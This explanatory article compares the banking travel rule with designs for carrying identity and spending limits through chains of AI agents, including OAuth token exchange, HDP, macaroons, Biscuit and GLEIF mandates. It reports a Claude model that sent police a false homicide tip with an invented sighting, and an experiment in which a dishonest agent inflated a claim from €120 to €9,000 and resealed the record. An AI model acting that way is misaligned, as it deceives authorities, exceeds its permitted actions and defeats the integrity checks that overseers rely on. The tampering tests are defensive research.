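The hotel needs the employer's name to apply a corporate rate and send an invoice, and Maria's to check her in. But it can't easily determine whether Maria was allowed to book on the company's behalf. The employer would have to vouch for that, much as the ordering bank vouches for its customer's details. If Maria used the company's assistant to book a family holiday, she would be the originator and her employer would only be operating the agent, but the request could look the same to the hotel as a business booking.

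### The tip that nobody asked for

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026 is a harder case. Anthropic had told the model to invent its own tasks, so the model both chose this task and carried it out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, which began "I may have information regarding this case." The model then claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the website contained no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty.

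Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) nevertheless lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among the unintended behaviours. Like Maria's "next Friday", the instructions left room for an unwanted action.

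Anthropic was the originator of the tip. No person or organisation had told the model to contact the police, but the model was carrying out Anthropic's instruction to invent and perform tasks, and nobody had instructed Anthropic to run the test. On a literal reading, the tip would have no originator, and a company could avoid being the originator by giving its agents vaguer instructions.

The police objected partly to being misled about who had sent the tip. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they said the system had presented fabricated information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". A label identifying the sender as Anthropic's software would have corrected that impression. But requiring every sender to identify themselves would be a poor solution, because some real witnesses will only come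 forward anonymously. Knowing only that the sender was software would still have helped the police.

Anthropic, the only organisation that could have identified the sender, discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model made it. The police say the company told them nine days after that, while Anthropic says it was ten. According to the police, the company shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

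An agent can have ordinary reasons to act without a customer's instruction. A travel company's agent, for example, might reserve ten rooms because it expects a conference to fill the city. The company is then the principal, and there is no customer to name. A company could misuse this category by presenting a customer's transaction as its own, just as a bank could misuse the exemption for payments it makes on its own behalf.

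### Should the operator answer for the chain?

One simple rule would be that the originator is always a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can hold rights and owe debts. The best argument for this starts from Otsuka and colleagues' point that agents have no legal personhood and get their authority from a human or organisation that has it. A hotel cannot recover €250 from a piece of software. The operator can also copy, reconfigure or delete an agent within seconds, so an agent named as the originator might no longer exist when a complaint arrives.

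This is a sound requirement, but it doesn't settle which legal person to name. Maria's chain includes her, three operators and at least one developer. A rule that always named the human at the start would make her the originator of everything the agents did, including a spa treatment that the booking agent added for no reason.

The main rival view is that the operator should answer for what its agent does, whoever started the task. The operator chooses the model, sets its permissions, keeps the logs and can switch it off. Maria has no such control over the booking agent and may not know it exists. Making operators responsible would give them a reason to prevent mistakes and let the hotel resolve problems with a company it can find. The Philadelphia police took a similar view in the statement that Fortune published, saying technology companies must take all steps necessary to prevent their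 systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. The travel rule also places its duties on the institutions in the chain.

Treating the operator as the originator works less well when the wrongdoing starts with the principal. Suppose Maria uses several booking services to reserve every room in town and resell them. Each operator may have followed its instructions, and a hotel that knows only the operators won't notice that the same person is behind all the bookings. If a chain has three operators, it is also unclear which one should be held responsible. The last is the easiest for the hotel to reach, but it may have faithfully carried out a request that another company's agent had already corrupted. When someone runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, the two rules give the same result because she is both principal and operator.

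The two answers are compatible if the originator doesn't have to be the party responsible for mistakes. In a bank transfer, for example, Maria is the originator, but her bank is responsible for the accuracy of her details. Under a similar rule for agents, the originator would be the person or organisation whose instruction they were carrying out. Each operator would be responsible for passing on the originator's identity and for anything its own agent did outside the instruction.

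Maria would then be the originator of the booking at €1,150, and the company whose agent lost her €900 limit would owe the extra €250. To find out which of the three companies that was, an investigator would need to know what each agent received and what it passed on.

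## How identity and authority can be carried from agent to agent

Several designs would make the lost €900 limit easier to trace by sending the hotel both the limit and a record of who passed it on. They differ mostly in who signs the record, which determines what a careless or dishonest agent can change without the hotel noticing.

### Trading one token for another

Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let one service act for a user at another, for example when a scheduling app reads someone's calendar. An authorisation server issues the app a token, and the calendar service accepts it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extended OAuth in 2020 to let a service trade the token it received for a new one to use at the next service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as a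 proposed standard.

An agent making this trade can send the server two tokens. The subject token represents the person the agent is working for, and the actor token represents the agent itself. The server checks both and issues a new token that names both parties. If every agent in Maria's chain does this, the hotel receives something like this (simplified):

```
{
  "iss": "authorisation server",
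  "aud": "hotel",
  "exp": "14:32",
  "sub": "Maria",
  "scope": "book-room",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel agent",
      "act": { "sub": "Maria's assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service it is for and the time it expires. Maria is the subject. The outermost actor is the agent now calling the hotel, and earlier agents are nested inside it, with the earliest deepest. The server normally signs the whole token, so anyone with the server's public key can check that nobody has altered it.

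When the hotel decides whether to accept the booking, the standard lets it consider only the top level of the token and the current actor, and calls the earlier actors "informational only". The hotel could refuse the request if it distrusts the booking agent, which is the current actor, but it would have to disregard any distrust of the travel agent. An investigator could still use this history afterwards.

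This caution makes sense because the earlier entries are only as reliable as the server that wrote them. The note *chain splicing writeup*, posted to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, points out that the standard does not require each agent to sign its own step.

The token also has no obvious place for Maria's €900 limit. An OAuth scope is a list of words such as "book-room", and each service defines what its words mean. The hotel and the server could agree on a word for "up to €900" or use a separate OAuth extension for structured permissions, but token exchange requires neither.

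The booking agent can't edit a signed token, but it can ask for a less informative one. If it sends the server only the subject token, the result is impersonation, and the hotel sees Maria but none of the agents. The server decides whether to allow this.

Token exchange works best within one organisation, or between companies that already trust each other's servers. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one handover well but lacks a way to chain several. The nested actors in an exchanged token record the original chain, but servers don't have to keep that record in any consistent way. *AIP* therefore overstates the problem when it describes exchanged tokens as having no record of the chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard lacks interoperable rules for preserving, extending,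 disclosing and validating the chain.

### Listing every handover

An explicit list of handovers would give the hotel something it can act on. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes adding one to OpenID Connect, a common login system built on OAuth. Despite its version number, OIDC-A is one author's proposal. For Maria's booking, the list might contain these entries:

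| From | To | Time | Scope | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Assistant | 14:00:00 | Travel | At most €900 |
| Assistant | Travel agent | 14:00:20 | Hotels | At most €900 |
| Travel agent | Booking agent | 14:01:05 | Reserve a room | At most €900 |

Each entry also names the server that issued or validated it. The hotel has to check that it trusts each of those servers, that the times are in order, that the recipient in one entry is the giver in the next, and that no entry widens the scope. It must also enforce any constraints. If the last entry allowed €1,150, the hotel could see that the limit had changed between the travel agent and the booking agent, and reject the booking.

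OIDC-A requires a token to name whoever most recently delegated authority, but the full list is optional, so the hotel might see only the travel agent and never learn about Maria. Constraints and signatures on individual entries are also optional. Without those signatures, the hotel has to trust that the server that signed the token copied the list correctly.

Comparing scopes also requires knowing what each scope includes. In one of Nagabhushanaradhya's examples, an agent with the scope "email calendar" passes on "calendar:view". Those words aren't a subset of the original ones, so the recipient has to know that access to a calendar includes viewing it. The hotel would likewise need to know what "hotels" includes.

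*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the authorisation server must sign every entry. The draft recommends that the agent handing over the task sign it too. If the hotel requires both signatures, a corrupt server can't invent a handover by the travel agent, and the travel agent can't later deny a handover it made.

Their design also requires evidence of what the user originally agreed to. In the draft's example, the record contains the on-screen text "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", the user's button click and the time of the click. A separate note records that the system took "manage cart" to include checking inventory. A record like this could help settle whether Maria meant this Friday or the next one. The hotel must reject the request if it can't verify the original authorisation.

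### Histories that grow with the task

The previous designs need a server to issue a new token at each handover. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) instead uses a single token that accumulates entries as it travels. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes it as a record of what a person authorised and which agents handled the task. The hotel might receive the following:

```
Principal:  Maria
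Intent:     "Book me a hotel room for at most €900"
Expires:    tomorrow at 14:00
            [issuer's signature]

1  Assistant      "Asking travel agent to find a room"     [signature]
2  Travel agent   "Asking booking agent to reserve it"     [signature]
3  Booking agent  "Reserving a room at €1,150"             [signature]
```

The issuer, which is whatever system Maria used to authorise the task, signs the part about her before any agent receives it. The signature on each later entry covers that original signature, all earlier entries with their signatures, and the new entry:

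signature₃ = Sign(original signature, entry₁, entry₂, entry₃)

If someone changed the first entry, its signature and the two after it would no longer match. The hotel can check this without contacting anyone, using only the issuer's public key, the current time and a session identifier. The identifier prevents someone from reusing the token in another session.

Every signature in the example is valid, even though the price is €250 too high. HDP records Maria's instruction but leaves the hotel's software to compare it with the booking. The instruction is ordinary text, so the hotel would need a person or a language model to read it, unless the two sides agree on a separate field for the price. HDP also does not detect when an agent writes a misleading summary of what it is doing.

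A larger weakness of the current version, 0.1, is that it uses the issuer's key for every signature, so the third signature doesn't prove that the booking agent wrote the third entry. Either the issuer signs each entry on the agents' behalf, or the agents hold its private key. If they hold the key, any of them could rewrite Maria's limit and sign the whole history again. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

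An agent can also remove entries from the end. If the booking agent deletes the last two entries, the remaining signature is still valid because it never covered them. The hotel would have to notice that the history stops at Maria's assistant even though the booking agent is calling. It needs a separate way to authenticate the caller to do that, which HDP does not provide.

### Permissions that can only shrink

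Attenuation has a simple formal statement. Let Sᵢ be the set of actions that an agent may take after handover i. Then for every handover:

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

Each agent may do only what the previous agent could do, so the last agent in the chain can do only what Maria allowed at the start.

If we consider only the room price, Maria's permission is S₀ = {prices up to €900}. Her assistant passes on the full amount, so S₁ = S₀. The travel agent sets aside €50 for its fee, so S₂ = {prices up to €850}. The booking agent can then reserve a room at €820 but not at €880, although Maria's permission covers both. If the travel agent instead wrote "up to €1,150", S₂ would contain prices that S₁ does not, and the handover would break the rule.

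The rule applies to every part of the permission together. Suppose Maria allowed up to €900 for June 12 to 14. An agent that passes on "up to €800, any dates in June" lowers the price limit but still breaks the rule, because S₂ includes a June 20 booking that S₁ excluded.

The sets may also be equal. Liu and colleagues' draft requires a "strict subset" in some places but allows an equal permission in another. A strict subset would force Maria's assistant to pass on less authority than it has at each handover, even when the next agent needs the whole budget.

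A recipient can enforce attenuation by comparing each permission with the one before it. Alternatively, each agent can add conditions to the token, and the final request has to meet all of them. If an agent adds "up to €1,150" to a token already limited to €900, the limit stays at €900.

Macaroons, a token design from 2014, work this way. They use a kind of seal called an HMAC, which is a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Suppose the hotel gives Maria a macaroon for her customer account. The hotel computes the first seal with a secret key K, and each holder who adds a condition uses the previous seal as the key for the next:

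seal₀ = HMAC(K, account number)
seal₁ = HMAC(seal₀, "price at most €900")
seal₂ = HMAC(seal₁, "one room only")

Each agent passes on the conditions but only the latest seal. The booking agent cannot work backwards from seal₂ to seal₀, so it cannot remove the €900 condition. The hotel starts from K, recomputes the seals and checks every condition.

A macaroon suits a service that checks its own tokens, but it suits a network of companies less well. *AIP* points out that verifying a macaroon requires the secret key, and anyone who has that key could also forge one. The seals also don't show who added each condition, so the hotel would learn that someone had limited the price to €900, but not that it was Maria.

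Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with digital signatures. A hotel can then verify a token with a public key that is useless for forging one. *AIP* uses Biscuit for chains of agents and adds rules for finding the keys and attaching the token to MCP and A2A requests. In Maria's case, the hotel would receive:

- a block signed by the system Maria uses, allowing travel bookings up to €900, a maximum of three handovers, and nothing after 14:30
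- a block signed by her assistant, giving the travel agent permission to book hotels up to €900
- a block signed by the travel agent, giving the booking agent permission to reserve one room at this hotel for up to €900.

The assistant and the travel agent must also state why they are handing over the task. An intermediary can add a narrower block, but cannot change or remove an earlier one without invalidating the token. After booking the room, the booking agent can add a final block recording the result and the cost. By default, this block shows only what the agent reported, although Maria's assistant or an outside party could check the result and sign it too.

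*AIP* tested the design with six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times, and the software rejected all 600. The test doesn't show how the software would handle other kinds of attack. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but did not stop an agent that handed the task on too many times or one that gave no reason for the handover.

The paper is less clear about whether the hotel's check would stop the €1,150 booking. Its standard rules compare a budget with a ceiling, but elsewhere it explains that the recipient confirms only that the stated budget is not negative. The hotel should therefore do its own check of the price against the ceiling.

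The ceiling also applies to each token separately, so it doesn't stop three agents from each spending Maria's full budget. *AIP* leaves control of the total to the software running the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that addresses this by keeping a shared history and budget. Its guarantee assumes that it approves actions one at a time, so parallel bookings would have to wait for each other.

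Attenuation also can't correct a mistake made at the start. Zhou and Zhang note that a language model may choose the initial scope. If Maria's assistant hears "nine hundred" as "nineteen hundred", every later handover can follow the rule and the hotel will still see a valid permission for €1,150.

### Mandates for organisations

If Maria is travelling for work, the hotel also needs to know whether she may commit her employer's money. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) is developing a way to show this. It runs the system of Legal Entity Identifiers, codes that can identify companies in payment messages. A digital version of the identifier already lets a company prove who holds a particular role there. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes extending this to software with an Agent Mandate Credential.

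In the working paper's main example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to exchange currencies up to a certain amount. When the agent orders a payment, it presents credentials for the company, the officer and its own mandate. The payment provider checks that these credentials link to one another, that nobody has revoked the mandate, and that the transaction is within the mandate's limits.

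For a business trip, the hotel would receive:

- a credential identifying Maria's employer
- a credential showing that the head of travel holds that job
- a mandate from the head of travel, allowing Maria's assistant to book approved hotels for up to €900 until the end of June.

The agent's digital identifier would be tied to the head of travel's identifier from the moment it was created. Anyone receiving the credentials could trace them to a company in a public register without asking the company to confirm each booking. An intermediary could not raise the limit without the head of travel's signing key.

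However, GLEIF has not decided whether an agent in a chain like Maria's may pass its mandate on to another agent, or whether each agent needs one directly from the organisation. If each agent needs its own, Maria's employer would have to issue a credential to a booking agent it may never have heard of. The proposed pilot for supplier payments does not cover chains of agents. GLEIF also has not yet defined the credential's exact fields or a standard way for payment providers to receive and check it.

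The proposal does not help if Maria is on holiday, because she has no Legal Entity Identifier. It could still identify the companies that run the agents.

### Withdrawing permission

Maria asks for a room and learns ten minutes later that her trip is cancelled. She tells her assistant to stop, but the booking agent already holds a valid permission.

| Design | How long permission lasts | Withdrawing it early |
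|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The server decides; the standard's examples range from a minute to an hour | Revoking Maria's original token does not automatically revoke tokens already traded for it |
| OIDC-A | Recommends a time limit | Entries can include an identifier for revocation, but there is no set procedure |
| Liu and colleagues' draft | Until the token expires | The hotel must check that the original token is still valid, and should check each agent's credential |
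| HDP | 24 hours by default | No way to revoke; the token works in its session until it expires |
| Macaroons | Until any expiry condition takes effect | The service that issued it can refuse it |
| *AIP* | Recommends less than an hour | Optional list of revoked keys, which the existing software does not enforce |
| GLEIF's mandate | The issuer sets dates | The issuer revokes it, and the recipient checks before acting |

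A hotel that makes no outside checks cannot learn that Maria has changed her mind. In HDP and *AIP*, this is the tradeoff for speed and independence from a central server, and short lifetimes limit the damage. This works for a hotel search that takes two minutes, but less well for Maria's standing instruction to book a room whenever a meeting appears in her calendar, because her agents would need frequent renewals.

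Checking whether credentials have been withdrawn can be slow. GLEIF estimates that verifying four linked credentials takes about a millisecond if the recipient has recent copies of the keys and revocation data, but several seconds if it has to fetch everything. At 28 million transactions a day, verification would occupy less than one server full time with recent copies, but thousands without them. Most recipients would therefore keep copies and accept that some are out of date. GLEIF suggests setting an explicit limit on their age, based partly on how easily someone could undo the transaction. A recipient could accept older copies for a refundable hotel booking than for a bank transfer.

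Withdrawing permission also becomes complicated when agents work for several people. Maria may cancel her permission while the same booking agent is still arranging Daniel's trip. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats permissions as a network of links. It can remove Maria's link without ending the agent's access, as long as another valid path remains.

None of this cancels a room that the agent has already booked. For that, Maria needs the hotel's cancellation policy.

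### A test with a medical claim

Donno and colleagues examined what happens when a recipient checks both the current caller and the authority passed down the chain. They compared six earlier designs and judged that only one had been fully evaluated on A2A. In their fictional example of a medical claim, a client started the request, the patient agent wrote the authorisation, the hospital agent validated the claim, and the insurance agent decided whether to pay.

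The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each adding a layer of protection to the one before. The processing times are medians and exclude network transit time.

| Configuration | What it adds | Processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; an ordinary A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement of who is calling and in what context | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
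| C2 | A sealed record of the original authorisation and the path it took | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

C1 gives the insurance agent information about the hospital agent, but not about who authorised the claim. The sealed record in C2 contains a digest of the authorisation, a short code that changes if anyone edits the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action. C3 shows that the hospital agent sent this request and that nobody changed it on the way. The request and the authorisation each have a single-use number, so an attacker who puts an old authorisation into a freshly signed request still fails.

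The full system took 5.11 milliseconds and produced a message of 3.87 kilobytes. In 5% of runs, processing took more than 13 milliseconds. These delays are small for agents that use language models. In a separate test, *AIP* found that two calls to a language model took about 2.7 seconds, while creating and checking the credentials took 2.4 milliseconds.

Donno and colleagues then tried 15 kinds of tampering, and the software rejected 14 of them. They impersonated a sender, edited requests, changed each of the five protected details of the authorisation, inserted an unauthorised participant, redirected the claim, and reused old or expired records.

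The exception was the added permission to approve the reimbursement, which the software accepted because it never checked whether the new set of permissions was a subset of the previous one (Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ). The test covered one component, and an outsider without the secret key could not have used the flaw to get a claim through the full system.

All 400 ordinary runs succeeded, and the software rejected all 500 repetitions of five of the attacks. The repetitions show that the software behaves consistently, but they don't measure how often it would stop an attack the researchers hadn't thought of.

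#### From €120 to €9,000

Even the full system did not stop the dishonest hospital agent that raised the limit from €120 to €9,000. After changing the amount, the agent computed a new digest, added its own entry to the path, resealed the record and signed a new request to the insurer.

C2's seal is an HMAC, like those in macaroons. The participants shared its key, so a valid seal proved only that one of them had made it.

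The originator's signature would remove this ambiguity. The client would sign "at most €120" with a private key that nobody else has. The hospital agent could read the limit and pass it on, but it couldn't produce the client's signature for €9,000.

The insurance agent would still need to test for attenuation. The originator's signature protects S₀, but an intermediary could grant too much in a later step unless the recipient compares that step with S₀. A signature also would not stop the hospital agent from claiming €120 for a treatment that never took place.

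It also matters whose signature counts as the originator's. In the prototype, the patient agent wrote the authorisation and made the first sealed record, and the entry linking it to the user was only symbolic. The patient agent's signature would have exposed the hospital agent's change, but it would not have shown what a patient wanted. The hotel has the same problem with Maria. Either her own device signs the €900 limit, or a company that has identified her signs it for her. In the second case, the company acts much like the ordering bank, and the hotel depends on the company's honesty.

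#### What the experiment leaves open

The setup was fixed, local and synthetic. The participants knew the path in advance and had each other's public keys from the start. Maria's travel agent, however, may choose a booking agent that the hotel has never encountered. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the hotel would obtain the right keys, replace them or learn that someone had stolen a private key.

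The prototype was tested on one computer, without several copies of the insurance agent running at once. Each copy would need to know which single-use numbers the others had already accepted, or an attacker could submit the same claim to two of them. The prototype also loses its record of these numbers when it restarts, so a claim that has not expired might be accepted again.

The attacks all changed specific pieces of data, so they can't show how often an honest agent would misread "at most €900" and sign the wrong limit.

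### Where standardisation stands

RFC 8693 is the only one of these designs that the IETF has published as a standard. Several of the others, including HDP and *AIP*, have Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that anyone can submit and that expire within six months. An Internet-Draft does not imply IETF support.

Many drafts from 2026 address the same gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone else. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) adds that those specifications were designed for a single trust domain and a few handovers. Prasad and colleagues propose six formats that differ in how much of the chain they reveal. Liu and colleagues' draft expired on September 18.

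The IETF has so far been reluctant to take up delegation tracing as a separate subject. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on accountability when agents act across several services. The IETF usually explores whether to create a working group through such sessions, but it declined this request on July 6.

The accompanying draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, proposes that the user's software, the agents and the services each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier, instead of putting the entire history in a token. An independent service would store the records, because an agent's own log is weak evidence in a dispute about that agent. An investigator could then compare what Maria's assistant sent with what the travel agent received, and find where the €900 disappeared.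 But this would mostly help after the booking, and only if every company took part.

A broader effort on agent communication protocols has more support. The IETF held a session on it in Vienna in July 2026. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, the presenters described six ways that agents interact, including chains of agents with several handovers. One participant asked what the trust boundary was. Forkast reported that attendees favoured creating a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. These counts are not binding.

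It is unclear whether the IETF settled that group's scope or discussed delegation tracing again at its November 2026 meeting. For now, companies that want Maria's identity and her €900 limit to reach a hotel have to choose a format themselves and persuade every other company in the chain to use it.

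## Where the travel rule fails in practice

Banks have common formats and a legal duty to pass on the sender's details, but those details still go missing. This is a compliance gap, in which a rule requires accurate data to reach the last institution in the chain and it doesn't. Companies that want to pass an originator's identity from one AI agent to the next don't have a common format.

Suppose Maria's $1,500 reaches the hotel's bank in Mexico without her address. The bank can't tell from the empty field alone why the address is missing, and the remedy depends on the reason.

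| Cause | What happened to the address | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No law | Nobody required the first institution to send it | Legislators |
| No enforcement | The first institution ignored the law, and nobody checked | Supervisors |
| Technical limits | The first institution sent it, and a system along the way cut it off | System operators and the banks that use them |
| Concealment | Somebody deleted it or left it out on purpose | The institution that did so |

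### Laws that nobody enforces

The best figures on adoption come from crypto, because FATF surveys countries every year on how they apply its standards to virtual asset service providers. FATF (2026) based its July update on answers from 147 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network. Of the 109 it counted on the travel rule, 91 (83%) had passed a law to implement it and another 11 were working on one.

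| Survey | Jurisdictions counted | Had passed a travel rule law | Had acted on it, as a share of those with a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 94 | 65 (69%) | 17 (26%) |
| 2025 | 117 | 85 (73%) | 35 (41%) |
| 2026 | 109 | 91 (83%) | 36 (40%) |

The share of jurisdictions with a law rose from 73% to 83%, partly because the number counted fell by eight. Six more jurisdictions had a law, but with the 2025 total, the share would have been 78%. Another 58 jurisdictions didn't answer the survey, and FATF assumes they have made no progress.

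Coverage is better where most trading happens. FATF publishes a table of its members and other important crypto markets, which together make up about 97% of the global market. In *The Most Important Takeaways from the FATF's Seventh Targeted Update*, Schwartzman (2026) counts 55 jurisdictions that have enacted the rule, out of the 63 in that table that don't ban VASPs outright.

Enforcement is much weaker. In the table above, "Acted" means that a supervisor had issued a finding or directive, or taken other action, over travel rule compliance. By 2026, supervisors in 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a law had never done so. (FATF's summary gives this share as "almost half", but the detailed count comes to 60%.) The share was almost the same in 2025, when 21 Analytics, a travel rule software vendor, reported it as 50 of 85.

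FATF suggests that many of the laws are new and that supervisors are still setting up or are helping firms fix problems informally. That can't be the whole explanation, because 65 jurisdictions already had a law in 2024. If the same ones answered both surveys, at least 29 had gone two years without acting on it. In some places, the rule also has little supporting regulation. Ukraine, for example, reports that it has enacted the travel rule but is still working on its law for licensing VASPs.

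Countries report all of this themselves. FATF also sends assessors, who give lower ratings. As of April 2026, only 43 of 149 assessed jurisdictions met or mostly met the standard on preventive measures, and 45 did not meet it at all. That standard covers customer checks as well as the travel rule. Some of the assessments are several years old and may miss recent reforms.

Even a perfect enforcement record would show only that supervisors were active. The update has no figure for how many transfers arrive with complete and accurate information, which is the figure the hotel's bank would want.

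### The sunrise problem

Maria wants to send virtual assets from her exchange in Ireland to a friend whose exchange is in Argentina. Ireland has the travel rule, but Argentina told FATF in 2026 that it had not enacted the rule. The Irish exchange must send Maria's details, though no law requires the Argentine exchange to accept them, store them or reply.

FATF calls this the "sunrise issue" because the rule takes effect in different countries at different times. FATF (2024) points out that the sending firm can demand compliance regardless of the law in the receiving firm's country. But if the Argentine exchange refuses, the Irish one has to turn away its customer or make the transfer with information missing. Incoming transfers are a worse problem because a transfer on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records virtual assets, can arrive before the receiving firm knows anything about the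 sender. The firm can then only hold the assets or try to return them.

Countries have dealt with this in different ways. Of the 65 that had a travel rule law in 2024:

- 15 let their VASPs deal only with foreign firms that were licensed or registered and followed the travel rule
- 5 required only that the foreign firm be licensed or registered
- 4 accepted foreign firms from particular countries or firms that complied with the rule
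- 12 allowed dealings with unlicensed firms if the VASP took precautions
- 10 allowed dealings with any foreign firm.

The strictest approach protects the data but cuts customers off from much of the world. The most lenient one makes compliant firms bear costs that their foreign competitors avoid. According to FATF, some offshore firms charge less because their compliance costs are lower.

The original problem shrinks as more countries pass laws, but Schwartzman argues that it is entering a second phase, in which the foreign exchange has a legal duty but nobody checks whether it complies. The Irish exchange still receives incomplete data and sends messages that get no answer. Schwartzman works for Notabene, which sells travel rule software and benefits when firms worry about compliance, but the enforcement figures support the argument.

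The Irish exchange may not even know whom to contact. Maria gives it her friend's wallet address, a string of characters that identifies a destination on the blockchain but doesn't reveal which company, if any, controls it. Public registers of licensed firms would help, but research that one company shared with FATF found at least 34 jurisdictions that regulate virtual assets without publishing such data.

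Her friend may also use an unhosted wallet, which is software that lets people hold virtual assets without a company in between. If both of them do, no institution takes part in the transfer, so nobody has a duty under the travel rule. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers for FATF's 2026 update, 58 rated it high, but only 31 of 133 collect data on how common they are. These transfers would remain outside the rule even if every country adopted and enforced it, because it gives duties to institutions. A similar rule for AI agents would have trouble with people who run agents on their own computers.

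### Information that gets lost on the way

Banks can lose Maria's details without anyone meaning to. The older message format on Swift gave a customer's name and address four lines of 35 characters each. With a long name and an apartment in Dublin, Maria might have appeared like this:

```
Maria de los Angeles Fernandez-Vill
Apartment 14, The Old Distillery Bu
27 North Anne Street
Smithfield
```

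The end of her surname is missing, and so are the city and the country. A bank further along can see that the message is incomplete but can't recover the missing text from it. Truncation also makes it harder to compare a name with a sanctions list or another bank's records.

The newer format, ISO 20022, has more room and separate fields for each part of an address. More than 98% of payment instructions on Swift now use it, but banks can still fill it with old data. In early 2026, about 65% of payment messages still carried the address as unstructured text, according to Swift.

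Software has to infer what each word in free text means. If Maria lived on a street called Calle de Cuba in Madrid, a sanctions filter might mistake the street for a country and stop her payment. The filter would be less likely to make this mistake if the country had its own field.

Banks had agreed in 2023 to stop using fully unstructured addresses in November 2026. Less than nine months before the deadline, Swift insisted that they had to meet it. Swift could not build a fallback because the address has to come from whoever starts the payment, and splitting "Calle de Cuba 12 Madrid" into fields afterward would mean guessing again. But on August 27, 2026 (the date given in PYMNTS's *ISO 20022’s Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps*), Swift postponed the change because large parts of the industry in every region were not ready. It promised an update on timing by December.

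The delay matters for the revised Recommendation 16 because FATF expects structured data to reduce errors and manual work by the end of 2030, when the new requirements take full effect. The delay also shows that a format can be in nearly universal use years before the information in it is of good quality.

A payment may then move to a domestic system that has no place for a foreign address, so the hotel's bank has to notice that the address is missing and ask for it. Two systems can also use ISO 20022 in incompatible ways. To prevent this, CPMI, an international committee of central banks, set out common requirements in *Harmonised ISO 20022 data requirements for enhancing cross-border payments* (2026). BIS, which hosts CPMI, notes that payment systems and banks are free to ignore them.

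VASPs have a different technical problem, which is that their messaging tools do not always connect. Many VASPs use a shared standard, modelled on ISO 20022, for the content of travel rule messages, but send the messages through competing commercial tools. Notabene pointed out in 2023 that some tools can identify only firms that subscribe to the same tool. Two exchanges can therefore use the same message format but have no way to send each other messages. A firm can subscribe to several tools, but this adds costs and technical work. Companies told FATF in 2024 that they had made some progress on connecting the tools, although differences in design and data protection requirements still made this difficult.

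Supervisors have not always accepted limitations in firms' tools as an excuse. One told FATF that it would penalise firms for failures even though their tools didn't work together. Another issued orders against a firm whose tool covered only some virtual assets or sent information late. Other firms had collected poor-quality data, which made their checks on it ineffective. Late data is a particular risk with virtual assets because the information travels separately from the assets. By the time the receiving exchange learns who sent them, its customer may have moved them elsewhere.

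### Banks that removed the sender

Better formats don't help when a bank wants to hide the information. Since 2005, US authorities have penalised several foreign banks for hiding the parties to dollar payments. Such payments usually pass through New York, where banks compare the names in each message with US sanctions lists, but they can check only what the foreign bank sends.

The charges in these cases mostly concerned sanctions, false records and weak controls, not the travel rule itself. The cases are still the clearest evidence of what a dishonest institution can do at the start or in the middle of a payment chain.

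In December 2005, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO agreed to pay $80 million to federal and state authorities. The Federal Reserve's order found that one of its overseas branches had removed the name of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, from that bank's payment instructions before sending the payments to ABN AMRO's New York branch. The New York branch did not receive the name even though the sending branch belonged to the same company. In 2010, ABN AMRO agreed to forfeit another $500 million to settle a criminal case.

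In August 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding the Iranian side of about 60,000 payments worth at least $250 billion. Its order quoted written instructions for staff who prepared the payment messages to type a full stop in a certain field if it was blank or identified the remitting bank. Otherwise, the Iranian bank's code might appear in the message to New York. Standard Chartered settled with the department for $340 million that month and paid $327 million to other authorities in December.

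Standard Chartered maintained that nearly all of the payments were legal under an exemption that the US kept until 2008. Its New York branch had no good way to check this, because the details it needed were gone. An automatic check that looked only for empty fields would also have accepted the full stop.

In June 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty and pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the US for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Employees had left the clients' names out of payment messages and asked other banks to do the same. New York's regulator also suspended part of the bank's dollar business for a year.

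These cases cannot show how common the practice was, because if a bank removes a name skilfully, the recipient sees an ordinary-looking message from a known institution. The dishonest hospital agent in Donno and colleagues' experiment had the same advantage.

### How cover payments hid the customer
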